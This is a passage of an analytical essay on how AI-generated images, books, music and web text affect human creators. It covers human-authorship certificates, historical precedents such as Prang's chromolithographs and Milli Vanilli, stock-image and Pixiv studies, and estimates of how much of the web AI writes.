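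At a cost of $2.50, then, no human illustrator has a reason to be the first to get a certificate. But suppose half of them get certificates anyway, perhaps because their union recommends it. Only a third of the remaining unlabelled pictures are now human, so the price falls to $7.33. An illustrator without a certificate makes 33 cents and one with a certificate makes 50, so the rest get certificates too. In the end every human picture has a certificate, and buyers can safely assume that any picture without one is AI work and pay $6 for it, even though the AI sellers have disclosed nothing.

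This is the unravelling described earlier, started by people who can prove their work is human-made. Human illustrators now make 50 cents a picture, down from $1 when nobody had a certificate. None of them can afford to stop certifying, because they would lose $1 on each uncertified picture.

The argument depends on keeping AI sellers from getting certificates. A false certificate raises the price of an AI picture from $6 to $10. If the certificate costs 10 cents per copy sold and the certifier catches one fake in ten, the penalty would have to be about $39 per copy to make cheating unprofitable. But human illustrators paying that fee would still break even if 72% of certified pictures were fake, because buyers would pay about $7.10 for a certified picture. This assumes that buyers judge the share of fakes correctly. A newspaper story about one well-known fake could make them trust the certificate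 far less than they should.

The $6 price is also rather pessimistic. It implies a retained value of 0.6, while the payment experiments suggest more than 0.85 for work by unknown makers. If buyers would pay $8.50 for a picture they knew was made by AI, an unlabelled picture in this example would always sell for at least that much, and no human illustrator would have to leave the market.

The greater threat to these illustrators is cheap work that buyers know is AI-made. AI pictures cost almost nothing to make, so competition could push their price down to $1. A buyer who values an AI picture at $8.50 and a human one at $10 would then pay at most $2.50 for the human one, because buying the AI picture would leave them $7.50 better off. A certificate can't close the gap between $2.50 and the $7 the illustrator needs, because it can only protect the extra value that buyers see in human work,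 which here is $1.50.

### The certificates on offer

The best-known third-party certificate that a person made a work is the "Human Authored" seal, which the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced for its members in January 2025. The Guild has since extended it to any author with a book published in the United States, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Opens Human Authored Certification to All U.S. Authors and Publishers* (2026). The seal is free for members, while other authors pay $10 per title and must prove their identity through an outside service. Every author signs a licence agreement, receives a registration number that anyone can look up in a public database, and may print the seal on the book's cover.

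The fee is $10, or 10 cents a copy for a book that sells only 100 copies, so the cost doesn't keep authors from using the seal.

The Guild relies on the author's signed promise and doesn't check the manuscript. It warns that anyone who makes a false claim could be liable for breach of the licence, trademark infringement and possibly consumer fraud. The Guild compares the arrangement to an ordinary publishing contract, in which the author promises that the book is original and the publisher takes the author's word. Its chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, told Publishers Weekly that scammers tend not to put in much effort, so the fee and paperwork should deter them.

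That is plausible for people who upload books by the hundred. The Guild also limits each author to ten titles a year without special permission, so Coral Hart would need 37 years to certify 370 romances. The obstacles are much less likely to deter a novelist who has one book and a large advance and wants to hide the use of AI.

The Authors Guild says it doesn't vet books because it knows of no truly reliable way to test for AI text. That reason now looks out of date, since the best detectors have become accurate and cheap. The Guild says it may buy detection software if it finds a reliable product. Even checking a random sample of registered books would make a false promise of human authorship riskier.

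Detection software wouldn't settle every case, though, because the Guild's definition of human authorship is hard to test. Authors may use a grammar checker that changes single words but not one that rewrites full sentences, and good detectors disagree about light editing. The rules on planning a book are even harder to enforce, because writers could take an entire plot from a chatbot and write every sentence themselves without leaving any evidence in the text. Publishers Weekly reports that brainstorming and outlining with AI don't disqualify a book, but the Guild's own guidance is stricter. It accepts them only at a very high level and regards using AI to develop characters and plot as outside the spirit of the scheme.

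By March 2026 more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles as human-written. That is a tiny part of the market, since one study of self-published genre fiction alone included nearly three times as many books. Almost all human-written books lack the seal, so shoppers can't yet conclude anything from its absence. Publishers could change this faster than individual authors, and the Guild has begun selling certifications to publishers in bulk.

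Books by People, a British company, certifies publishers. Publishers Weekly's *Frankfurt Book Fair 2025 Identity Stamps* (2025) reports that the company combines human evaluation, text analysis and a review of the publisher's editorial process. Four independent presses signed up as founding partners, and the first certified book was *Telenovela* by Gonzalo C. Garcia. This is a more thorough check than a signature, and an editor who has seen a book's early drafts is well placed to vouch for its author. But it leaves out self-published writers, whose readers have the most reason to wonder whether a person wrote the book. Created by Humans, which launched in 2024, lets authors verify themselves and also offers to license their work collectively to AI companies. The Society of Authors runs the British equivalent of the Guild's seal.

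The livestreamed drawing bets in the Chinese art community test skill directly and can settle disputes. But a certificate has to be practical for every work, and an artist can't spend four hours redrawing each commission.

### Whether a certificate raises the price

No published study seems to have measured whether any of these seals raises a book's price or sales. The closest evidence comes from studies of work without certificates, and it is mixed. Buyers on the art platform that Du and colleagues studied rewarded an apparent sign of human work, but Abel and Johnson's readers offered almost nothing extra for it. If the readers' response holds for whole books, a seal would add little to the price of a novel by an unknown author. It may be worth more to an author with an established readership, or to one who has been falsely accused of using AI.

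Pop music has the clearest premium for human work, but the Guild's scheme covers only books, and musicians can't charge more for a certified song on a streaming service. Friedrichsen and colleagues explain that these services divide royalties by each artist's share of streams. Proof of human authorship would therefore earn musicians more only if it changed what people chose to play. The researchers expect that skilled human musicians could still receive a significant share of royalties if listeners could easily find music they knew people had made.

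Bandcamp's ban on AI music is an attempt to assure listeners of human authorship across the whole shop. Listeners don't need a seal on each album if they trust Bandcamp to keep AI music out. To earn that trust, Bandcamp has to catch AI uploads without removing human musicians whose recordings merely sound unusual.

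## What earlier mass-produced media show

Older media can show how a market settles over decades, whereas the label experiments lasted minutes and most of the platform rules are only a year or two old. Long before AI, publishers, cinema owners and record producers replaced human work with cheaper substitutes, sometimes openly and sometimes in secret.

Four cases from the American market differ in how much buyers knew and in the consequences for sellers. From the 1860s, a Boston printer sold colour copies of oil paintings and said that they were copies. A book syndicate hid the writers of the Hardy Boys and Nancy Drew behind invented authors for decades. Around 1930, cinemas replaced their musicians with recorded sound, which any filmgoer could hear. In 1990, the public learned that the pop duo Milli Vanilli hadn't sung on their album. Of these sellers, only Milli Vanilli's record company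 had to offer refunds.

### Prints that passed for paintings

In 1866 Louis Prang's Boston firm began selling colour reproductions of oil paintings, which he called chromos, short for chromolithographs. A craftsman copied the painting onto a series of flat stones, usually one for each colour, and printers pressed the paper against each stone in turn. Prang's version of a painting by Eastman Johnson needed 26 stones, according to Philadelphia Print Shop's *The Barefoot Boy*. The stones took three months to make, and the first run took another five months to print.

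Prang wanted his chromolithographs to pass for paintings. *Industry and Education in Prang's Chromolithograph Company* (Clapper, 1995) quotes his definition of a proper chromo as an imitation "so close as to require a careful examination to detect the difference". In September 1868 the firm's promotional journal, *Prang's Chromo*, reprinted a newspaper's opinion that only an expert could tell the prints from the originals. Most of the prints cost between $3 and $6, while a painting cost roughly ten to a hundred times as much.

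Buyers knew what they were getting, though. The firm's catalogue called the pictures chromos, its journal had published an article on how printers made them, and a surviving copy of *The Barefoot Boy* still has Prang's label on the back. The journal also reprinted a columnist who wrote that a chromo gave more pleasure once you knew how many complicated steps had gone into it. Prang could disclose the process and use it to sell the pictures because it involved a great deal of skilled labour.

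Some of the praise was advertising. Prang regularly gave prints to well-known people and quoted their thanks. The Mark Twain Project's *To Louis Prang and Company* (2007) reproduces a February 1871 letter in which Twain told the firm that one of its chromos held "the place of honor in my study" and apologised for not having had time to publish a notice about it. Sales are better evidence of what the public thought. Clapper reports that Prang and other publishers sold hundreds of thousands of chromos between 1866 and 1876.

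The art critic Clarence Cook was less pleased. He called the prints deceptive facsimiles that would leave people unable to recognise real art, according to Winterthur's *Arthur F. Tait*. E. L. Godkin, the editor of *The Nation*, attacked the buyers in his essay "Chromo-Civilization", collected in *Reflections and Comments 1865-1895*. He blamed an adultery scandal involving the Brooklyn preacher Henry Ward Beecher partly on a "pseudo-culture" that cheap periodicals, public lectures and small colleges had spread, along with "a desire to see and own pictures". He thought that people with a smattering of culture had come to believe they were cultured.

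Godkin's complaint gave people who liked their chromos no reason to return them, and it had little to do with how the prints were made. American Heritage describes Godkin and his friend Charles Eliot Norton as deploring almost everything about the country after the Civil War, including its politicians, immigrants and newly rich.

Prang told painters that a good chromo would make them famous and help them sell more paintings, but some refused to let him copy their work because they feared it would hurt their sales. *Group of Chickens*, by the animal painter Arthur Tait, was Prang's first great success, but Tait later told Prang that the chromos had completely destroyed the sales of his own specialities.

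Earlier prints, by contrast, had helped Tait. The New York firm Currier & Ives had published hand-coloured prints of his scenes of the American West, and Winterthur reports that their success raised both his reputation and the value of his paintings. One difference is that most of those prints could not be mistaken for oil paintings, whereas a Prang chromo could hang in an oil painting's place and look nearly the same. A single painter's experience can't prove that close imitation caused the different outcome, since Tait was also selling different subjects by then. But it fits illustrators' worry today that a substitute does the most harm when buyers can barely tell it apart.

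Painters rarely shared in the profits. Benjamin Stone sold Prang a picture called *Harvest*, with the right to reproduce it, for $50. By Stone's account, it brought in $21,000 in its first year at $5 a copy, or 4,200 copies. A 10% royalty would have paid Stone $2,100. Tait got an offer of 10%, but only for the first two years, and Prang kept some prints in stock for decades. Clapper acknowledges that Stone may have exaggerated but concludes that business people, not artists, benefited most.

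The boom ended without any exposure or scandal. By about 1870 Prang was complaining that other publishers called every coloured lithograph a chromo, and in the late 1870s cheaper competitors and a saturated market forced him to cut production. He turned to greeting cards and printed almost 5 million in 1881, according to the Online Archive of California's *Jay T. Last Collection of Printing and Publishing*. In the 1890s photographic printing made the lithographers' skills obsolete.

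### Authors who never existed

In 1905 Edward Stratemeyer founded the Stratemeyer Syndicate, which produced children's series including the Bobbsey Twins, Tom Swift, the Hardy Boys and Nancy Drew. The syndicate supplied outlines, paid freelance writers to turn them into books, edited the results and offered them to publishers. The covers carried the names of invented authors, such as Franklin W. Dixon for the Hardy Boys and Carolyn Keene for Nancy Drew.

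Stratemeyer's writers gave up royalties and bylines for a flat fee, which early on was about $100 a book, according to an article in The Atlantic quoted by Boing Boing (2015). The Los Angeles Times' *The Real-Life Heroine Who Wrote Nancy Drew* reports that Mildred Benson, who wrote most of the first 30 Nancy Drew books, got $125 for each and no royalties. Estimates of how many books Stratemeyer sold range from 200 million to 500 million, so even by the lowest estimate the fees were tiny compared with sales.

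Readers didn't know any of this for decades. The secret came out gradually, as former writers talked and researchers obtained company papers. Keeline notes in *Who Wrote the Hardy Boys?* that Leslie McFarlane's part in the series became generally known through his 1976 autobiography, *Ghost of the Hardy Boys*. Few of the other writers' names came out then.

Nobody seems to have published sales figures showing whether readers bought fewer books afterwards, but publishers behaved as if sales would not suffer. Grosset & Dunlap, which had published the series for decades, fought the Syndicate in court over the rights. According to Book Riot's *What Was the Stratemeyer Syndicate*, the Syndicate could then take its books to any publisher, while Grosset & Dunlap kept only the hardcover rights to the titles it already had. In 1984 Simon & Schuster bought the Syndicate. *Ghostwriting in the Mega Books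 Era* (2015) explains that an outside company then hired new ghostwriters, who also had to write their own outlines. The books still carried the invented names. Simon & Schuster probably would not have bought the business and continued the ghostwriting if it had expected readers to object.

The readers who found out seem to have become fond of the ghostwriters. An essay on the history website Bunk calls Nancy Drew "a factory product", but its author, who had loved the books without knowing who wrote them, is delighted to discover Benson and calls her the queen of the ghostwriters. The Los Angeles Times called Benson a heroine in its headline. If anyone looked bad, it was the company, which had paid her $125 a book.

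The disclosure did little harm for several reasons. Children had bought the books for Nancy Drew, and a different author's name on the cover wouldn't have changed the plot. By the time the news spread, many of the original readers were adults who had finished the books long ago. Carolyn Keene had also never given a talk, described her childhood or done anything else that might make a reader feel cheated. Invented names have a similar function on streaming playlists that contain commissioned music.

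The invented names didn't make weak books sell, however. The website *Stratemeyer Syndicate* lists several series that barely sold, such as the White Ribbon Boys and the Nowadays Girls. Readers could judge a series from one volume, and they dropped those they disliked without needing to know who wrote them.

The Syndicate's effect on other children's authors is harder to determine. But the Syndicate did show that a company could own the characters and the author's name, and so treat any one writer as replaceable. Its writers still had work, but they lost their claim to the books they wrote.

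### Canned music

Silent films needed live music, so in the 1920s many cinemas employed a pianist, an organist or an orchestra. *The Jazz Singer* brought synchronised sound to the screen in 1927, and cinema owners soon began to dismiss their musicians.

Estimates of how many musicians lost work vary widely. The trade paper Exhibitors Herald World (1929) put the number at 5,000 by late 1929. A history by the American Federation of Musicians, the musicians' union, says that 20,000 lost their jobs within two years of the first talking film. *Canned Music* (1930), published in New Zealand's Poverty Bay Herald in February 1930, estimated that 70,000 musicians were unemployed. That figure can't be a count of union members dismissed from cinemas, since only about 30,000 members had worked in theatre orchestras.

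The union responded by spending about half a million dollars on newspaper advertisements, after collecting a defence fund from those 30,000 members over 18 months. Pessimists Archive's *When Hollywood Union Members Embraced Artificial Music* puts this spending at about $9 million in 2025 money. The advertisements had titles such as "Is Art to Have a Tyrant?" and showed a sinister robot playing or destroying music. Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots* describes how they asked the public to demand human players. They ran in 800 newspapers, according to Harvard Business Reports (1930).

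The New York branch of the union reprinted the history told in Kelley (2010), in *Music History*, with an introduction admitting that the musicians had "found that the public was not on their side". Talking films became popular very quickly, and the cinema orchestra disappeared.

No one seems to have surveyed audiences at the time, so the reasons are partly guesswork. The most obvious is that recorded sound let filmgoers hear the actors' voices for the first time. The union was asking them to give up the talking, or at least resent it, for the sake of an accompaniment that most had not come to hear. A single ticket also covered the whole show, so filmgoers who missed the orchestra couldn't pay extra for it. They could only stay at home or look for a cinema that still had one.

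The campaign also depended on audiences hearing a loss of quality, and many probably didn't. Recordings might have replaced a fine orchestra in a large city, but in a small town they replaced whoever was available to play the piano. And since audiences could see the empty orchestra pit, the union had no deception to expose and could only argue that people ought to care.

Strikes didn't work much better, because a cinema that could show films without an orchestra lost little when the orchestra struck. Musicians in various theatres walked out, and in a few places other theatre workers joined them, but Harvard Business Reports found that sound films had weakened the musicians' bargaining position in San Francisco and elsewhere.

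Musicians weren't united either. Hollywood studio musicians were earning £2 an hour to record music for films, and the New Zealand newspaper described them as lukewarm about the campaign. The technology reduced the number of musicians cinemas needed, but it made the few who recorded for the studios better off, and they belonged to the same union as those who lost their jobs.

### Two faces for other people's voices

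Rob Pilatus and Fabrice Morvan, the two members of Milli Vanilli, appeared on the jacket of the album *Girl You Know It's True*. The notes inside credited the vocals to "Fab and Rob", according to REDEF. But the German producer Frank Farian had used other singers, and Pilatus and Morvan mouthed the words in videos and on stage. The album had sold about 7 million copies by late 1990.

At a Milli Vanilli concert for MTV in July 1989, the backing track stuck and repeated part of one line until Pilatus ran off the stage, according to Stereogum's *30 Years Ago Milli Vanilli Won The Only Grammy*. The duo still won the Grammy for best new artist seven months later. The accident showed that they were miming at that concert, but it didn't prove who sang on the album, because singers sometimes mimed to their own recordings.

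In November 1990 Farian fired the pair and announced that they hadn't sung on the record. They admitted it, and within days the recording academy revoked their Grammy, the first time it had done so in the prize's 33 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Milli Vanilli's Grammy Rescinded by Academy* (1990). Their record company, Arista, voided their contract and deleted the album from its catalogue, according to EBSCO.

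Buyers then sued, and the New York Times' *Judge Rejects Milli Vanilli Refund Plan* (1991) reported at least 26 lawsuits accusing Arista of fraud. The company first offered up to $3 off future purchases, which it said would cost $25 million or more. A Chicago judge rejected the plan because customers would have had to buy something else to get their money. One lawyer, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1991), objected that Arista would profit from people it had defrauded.

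The judge gave preliminary approval to a second offer in late August 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Approves Milli Vanilli Settlement*. The offer paid $1 for a single, $2 for an album or cassette and $3 for a compact disc to anyone who could prove they had bought it before 27 November 1990. Concertgoers could claim $2.50. *Small Victory for Milli Vanilli Fans* reports that up to 10 million buyers were eligible and could keep the recordings.

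Even if all 10 million buyers had owned a compact disc and kept the receipt, the refunds would have come to $30 million. Most people don't keep receipts for singles, so the refunds are weak evidence of how cheated buyers felt. A class action needs only a few angry customers and a lawyer, and a federal judge in Philadelphia refused to let two similar cases proceed as class actions. Arista may have lost more by withdrawing the album, one of the best-selling records of its time, which it did before any court ordered it to pay.

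Pilatus and Morvan, the duo on the jacket, suffered more than Farian, who had planned the deception. They told the Los Angeles Times, in *Rob, Fab Get Their Lives in Sync*, that the industry had met them with silence. Michigan Public (2025) argues that the public shaming fell more on the duo and the academy than on Farian, who was the most responsible. The songs were the same before and after the announcement, so the quality of the music does not explain this treatment.

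### Why buyers got refunds in only one case

| | Colour prints | Stratemeyer books | Cinema sound | Milli Vanilli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was substituted | Prints for oil paintings | Flat-fee writers for the named author | Recordings for live players | Hidden singers for the credited ones |
| Did buyers know? | Yes | No, for decades | Yes | No |
| Who objected | Critics and some painters | Some of the writers | The musicians' union | The academy, buyers and their lawyers |
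| Sales | Strong for ten years, then a glut | The series carried on under the same names | Talking films took over | Arista withdrew the album |
| The people who did the work before | Some painters lost sales | Writers gave up royalties and credit | Most cinema musicians lost their jobs | No trade was displaced |

A false credit can't be enough to make buyers angry, because the name Carolyn Keene was as false as the singing credit to Pilatus and Morvan. But Pilatus and Morvan were real people who claimed a performance as their own. Fans had watched them, bought tickets to see them and seen them accept a prize for their singing. Nobody had a comparable relationship with Carolyn Keene. A ghostwritten memoir falls between the two, since the person on the cover exists and lived the life but didn't write the sentences.

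Tait's quarrel with Currier & Ives suggests that makers see their names in much the same way. In 1865 the firm reissued one of his pictures as a smaller, cruder print without consulting him. Winterthur reports that he was more upset to find his signature displayed prominently on a print he hadn't approved than by the reuse itself, which was legal.

The claimed performance may not be the whole explanation, because Milli Vanilli's case differs from the Syndicate's in other ways. The academy had just given the duo a prize and had its own reputation to protect, while Carolyn Keene had won no prize. Farian's confession also settled the facts in a day, while the truth about the Hardy Boys came out over years. Four cases are too few to tell how much each of these factors mattered. All of them except the confession apply to Thélyson Orélien's novel, and the prize jury and the German publisher acted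 without one.

Loss of quality, by contrast, hurt sales but didn't lead to refunds or apologies. Prang's market suffered when "chromo" came to mean cheap prints, and the Syndicate's weaker series failed on their own. Buyers will stop buying something that gets worse even if they don't know how it was made. Good quality, however, didn't protect Milli Vanilli.

Organised workers made little difference. The cinema musicians' union had a large fund and advertised across the country, but it lost. Prang's painters had no union, yet some kept their work out of his catalogue, because he couldn't reproduce a painting without first getting hold of it. Workers seem to have had much more power when the seller needed something from them than when they appealed to the public. The Syndicate's writers had no union and nothing to withhold, since the company could always hire someone else.

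Openness didn't protect workers either. Prang and the cinemas were honest with buyers, but Tait and the orchestras still ended up worse off. A rule requiring labels on AI work would prevent another deception like Milli Vanilli's, but on this evidence it wouldn't protect workers' livelihoods.

### Where AI is different

People made every one of these works. Skilled craftsmen drew on Prang's stones, Hollywood musicians played on the soundtracks, and good singers sang on Milli Vanilli's album. When a secret came out, the public could credit the person who had done the work. Readers of Nancy Drew learned about Mildred Benson, and Pilatus said that he wanted to give the Grammy to the real singers. If readers learn that a language model wrote a favourite series, they have no Benson to admire, unless the person who typed the prompts counts. The fact that the Syndicate got off lightly is therefore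 weak evidence of how an AI-written series would fare, at least among readers who like to think that someone wrote it.

Human labour also limited how much these businesses could produce. The Syndicate published about 1,400 books between 1905 and 1985, about 17 or 18 a year. Coral Hart has produced 370 AI-written romances since 2025, more than a quarter of that total. Prang issued roughly 160 of his best chromos in ten years, yet he and his competitors had saturated the market by the end of the 1870s. A picture generator needs no printing stones or five-month print run, so a glut like the one that ruined the chromo trade in about a decade could happen much faster.

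Prang needed a new painting for each new print. He paid badly, but he had to pay something, and a painter such as Tait could refuse his terms or use the next order to argue for better ones. A company that runs an image generator needs human pictures to train it, but can then produce any number of new pictures of chickens without going back to the painters.

In both of the secret cases, an insider revealed the secret, McFarlane in a memoir and Farian in an announcement. A backing track that stuck in front of an audience changed nothing. A novelist who works alone with a chatbot has no such insider, but AI detectors are a risk that the Syndicate never faced.

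These four cases also all eventually became public. If a producer in the 1980s hired hidden singers and everybody kept quiet, the record is still on sale under the wrong names and doesn't appear in any history of the subject. The same is true of books by ghostwriters who kept their promise of secrecy. So there were probably more well-kept secrets than the famous examples suggest.

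## Stock images, search text, background music and templated reports

Children who read the Hardy Boys wanted another adventure and mostly didn't care who wrote it. People care even less who produces stock images, search text, background music and templated reports. A designer licenses a stock photograph to fill a corner of a brochure, and a shopper reads a product description to find out whether a kettle holds a litre. A café plays a jazz playlist so that the room isn't silent, and an investor glances at a short earnings story to see whether profits rose.

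Buyers in these markets want a job done and rarely learn who made the product. Mistakes also do little harm or are easy to spot. A designer can see a sixth finger in an image before paying, a café can skip a dull track, and an investor can check a report's profit figure against the company's own announcement. A seller whose hidden AI use is exposed should therefore lose little, because buyers had no attachment to the maker. Most of the resistance comes from the makers whom AI displaces and from search engine and streaming companies.

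### Stock images

Stock image marketplaces license ready-made pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies one that offers almost half a billion images and videos. In December 2022 the marketplace announced that artists could sell AI images but had to label every image they made even partly with AI. It barred AI images of brands such as Starbucks or Tesla because of copyright worries. The policy took effect six months later.

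The ban on AI images of brands let Goldberg and Lam use brand images as a comparison group. They sorted 3.3 million images into 1,841 small markets by search keyword, and 395 of the keywords were brands. Suppose monthly uploads of tennis ball pictures rise from 100 to 250 while uploads of Starbucks pictures rise from 100 to 110. Whatever raised Starbucks uploads by 10% probably raised tennis ball uploads too, so only the rest of the increase counts as the effect of AI. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

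Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives the latest estimates for this marketplace:

| Effect of admitting AI images | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Estimated quality | +10% | +2% |

Buyers bought AI images even though the images were labelled, could be filtered out, and cost the same as human images under a subscription. In the 2025 analysis, the share of new images that sold fell by about five percentage points overall and by slightly more among human images, which suggests that the labelled AI images sold at least as well as human ones. This agrees with the small label effects in the payment experiments, and here the buyers were businesses spending their own money.

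Human artists lost sales, and on the newer figures, the artists as a group had to upload about 30% more images to make the same number of sales. An artist earns roughly $1 when a subscriber on a $30 plan for ten images uses one of their pictures, so few artists can afford to make many that don't sell.

The loss to human artists is better established than the growth of the market. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold, but not when, so they assumed it sold in its first month. When they changed that assumption, the growth in total sales shrank from about 48% to 13%, while the fall in human sales stayed at about a third. Some artists may also have switched from tennis balls to brands after AI arrived, which would make the effect look larger than it was. The quality scores are only a proxy, and in the 2025 analysis they measured how closely a picture resembled the ones that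 used to sell.

Human artists also faced less pressure in markets that mostly show people, where uploads of human-made images fell by about 17%, against 23% elsewhere. Goldberg and Lam point out that every picture of a person needs a release, which is permission to use that person's likeness. A release may be hard to get for an AI-generated face that happens to look like someone, so a photographer with a model's signed release can offer buyers something useful.

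Sellers on this marketplace have little reason to hide their AI use. Labeling an image as AI-generated loses them few sales, and the marketplace suspends the account of anyone it catches lying and removes all their images. A designer who licenses an AI image for a brochure knows where it came from, but the people who read the brochure usually don't.

### When viewers follow the artist

Illustrators who publish under their own names face a harder version of the same competition. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studies Pixiv, the largest website for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. Artists post most of their work there for free and earn money from subscriptions and commissions. In October 2022 Anlatan launched NovelAI's image generator, which was unusually good at this style.

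Kim and colleagues compared illustrators with comic artists, who were less exposed to the new tool because early generators couldn't keep a character's hair and clothes the same in every panel. In the month after the tool's launch, AI work made up about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but 4% of new comics.

Illustrators who didn't use AI cut their uploads by 10.1% relative to comic artists. The drop was 14.3% among those who linked to commercial pages, such as paid subscriptions, and disproportionately large among the most prolific 1%. Illustrations also got fewer bookmarks. Viewers who bookmark an artist's pictures may later pay for more of them, so fewer bookmarks can eventually mean less income.

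Kim and colleagues tested whether competition from AI mattered by measuring how many AI posts each franchise, such as Pokémon, attracted. Uploads and bookmarks fell more for illustrators whose main franchise had more AI work. Illustrators might also have stopped posting because they feared that someone would train AI on their work, but that fear alone doesn't easily explain this pattern.

The most exposed illustrators avoided tags that were common on AI posts and spread their work over more franchises. An illustrator who had drawn only Pokémon, for example, might add Naruto. Fewer than 0.5% of existing artists took up AI, so most of the AI pictures came from newcomers.

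Pixiv asks uploaders to flag AI work and runs its own detector to catch false answers, so most viewers could tell which pictures were AI-made. Human illustrators still lost attention. Comparing them with comic artists may understate their loss, because comic artists also faced some AI competition. Comic artists probably face more now that image generators are better at keeping a character consistent.

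### Why the middle may disappear

If buyers accept AI pictures for ordinary jobs, human artists may survive only by making work that AI can't match. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, turned this idea into a model. In it, the cost of human work rises with the square of its quality. AI work is cheap, but its quality has a ceiling. A buyer's gain from a purchase is

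*θ* × *q* − *p* − *β* × ln(1 + *η* × *D*)

where *q* is quality, *p* is the price and *θ* is what the buyer would pay for each point of quality. The last term is the nuisance of searching through AI work. It grows with the amount of AI work on the market (*D*), and *β* and *η* set how fast.

Leave out the search term for a moment. Suppose a human picture of quality *q* costs $*q*² to make, AI can make a picture of quality 3 for 50 cents, and everything sells at cost. Here is what three buyers would choose:

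| Buyer's value per point of quality | Best human picture | Gain from human picture | Gain from AI picture | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | Quality 4, price $16 | $16 | $23.50 | AI |
| $10 | Quality 5, price $25 | $25 | $29.50 | AI |
| $12 | Quality 6, price $36 | $36 | $35.50 | Human |

Before AI, the first two buyers would have paid people for better pictures than AI can make, but now they accept lower quality for a tiny price. Human pictures between quality 3 and about 6 no longer have any buyers, so their makers have to improve a lot, switch to AI or leave the market. Zhang and Zhang call this gap the "middle-class hollow". If better software raised AI's maximum quality from 3 to 4, a human picture would need a quality of about 8 to find a buyer.

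The search cost is the same whether the buyer chooses a human or an AI picture, so it doesn't affect which one they prefer. But it can still make buyers give up on the market. In the model, cheaper AI leaves society worse off when buyers are very sensitive to clutter, even though prices fall.

Zhang and Zhang also simulated the transition with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers over 200 rounds. The creators learned by trial and error whether to carry on, retrain, adopt AI or leave. The market slumped at first because incomes fell faster than creators could retrain, then partly recovered. Creators who competed on technical skill dropped out, while those who moved towards ideas and meaning survived.

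This simulation is weak evidence that human creators will survive, because Zhang and Zhang chose settings under which some of them would. Its prediction of a split is more interesting, and the stock image data partly fit it. Human artists moved into niches, and the quality of the remaining human pictures rose, which suggests that weaker artists left. But every image on that marketplace costs the same, so the data can't show whether buyers would pay a high price for the best human work.

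There is about an 85% chance that the market will still tolerate unlabelled AI stock pictures in brochures, adverts and articles at the end of 2029. The forecast would be wrong if a leading marketplace banned AI images because its customers had lost business by using them.

### How much of the web AI writes

The best estimates of AI use in search text and product copy cover the whole web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text, so the share of pages they flag isn't the true share of AI-written pages.

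The simplest correction is

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

If a detector flags 20% of pages, catches 80% of AI text and wrongly flags 2% of human text, the true share of AI pages is (0.20 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 23%. Visokay and colleagues extended this calculation by using different error rates for different kinds of page. They estimated false alarms from pages that predate ChatGPT, since people must have written nearly all of them.

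They found that about 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

Most of the growth came from obscure websites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many well-linked sites link to them. AI text was on 11.6% of pages in the best-connected group, which includes Wix and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% in the least connected. The two least connected groups, which include a dog-walking service in Louisville, a French roofing contractor and a pizza restaurant, accounted for 79% of the overall increase. Visitors to a roofer's website want to know what the roofer does and how to call, and they are unlikely to care who wrote the text.

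These estimates include more than AI-produced pages, since a page that a roofer wrote and a chatbot revised can count as AI-edited. Other studies have used different definitions and reached quite different figures.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith et al., 2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam et al., 2026) classified roughly 35% of newly published English-language websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The marketing agency Graphite looked only at articles, such as news stories, blog posts and listicles, and found that the share written mainly by AI had stayed near 50% for more than a year (reported in Axios, *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, 2026).

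| Study | Pages counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages from after ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites, mid-2025 | About 35% |
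| Graphite | New articles, since early 2025 | About 50% |

Much of the spread arises because some of these studies count old pages, such as those from 2015, and others don't. That doesn't explain why two studies that used the same detector on English pages from the same archive reached 10% and 33%. Bestvater and colleagues' 10% is the share of pages the detector flagged, without a correction for the AI text it missed. They may also have set a higher bar for what counted as AI. The 33% is probably the better estimate of the share of English pages that AI had some part in writing, and the share it wrote entirely must be lower.

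Graphite's estimate of AI-written articles should also be discounted. eWeek's *AI Now Writes Half of the Internet, but Still Ranks Behind Humans* reports that Graphite's method classified about 5% of articles from before ChatGPT as AI-written, and most of those were presumably false alarms. The plateau Graphite found doesn't contradict the acceleration that Visokay and colleagues found, because even if AI writes a constant half of new articles, its share of all pages keeps rising as new pages accumulate. Graphite also counted only articles, so it would have missed pages such as a dog walker's price list.

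### What the search engine objects to

Google can make a web page almost worthless by ranking it lower in search results, and its policy doesn't forbid AI text. Google tells website owners that generative AI can be useful for research and for adding structure to original content, but warns that using it to make many pages "without adding value for users" may break its rule against scaled content abuse.

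Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced that rule. It covers content produced in bulk mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help people, "no matter how it's created". Google's earlier policy covered automatically generated content, so the 2024 version is broader and less concerned with AI. A firm that paid 200 people to write such pages by hand would also break it.

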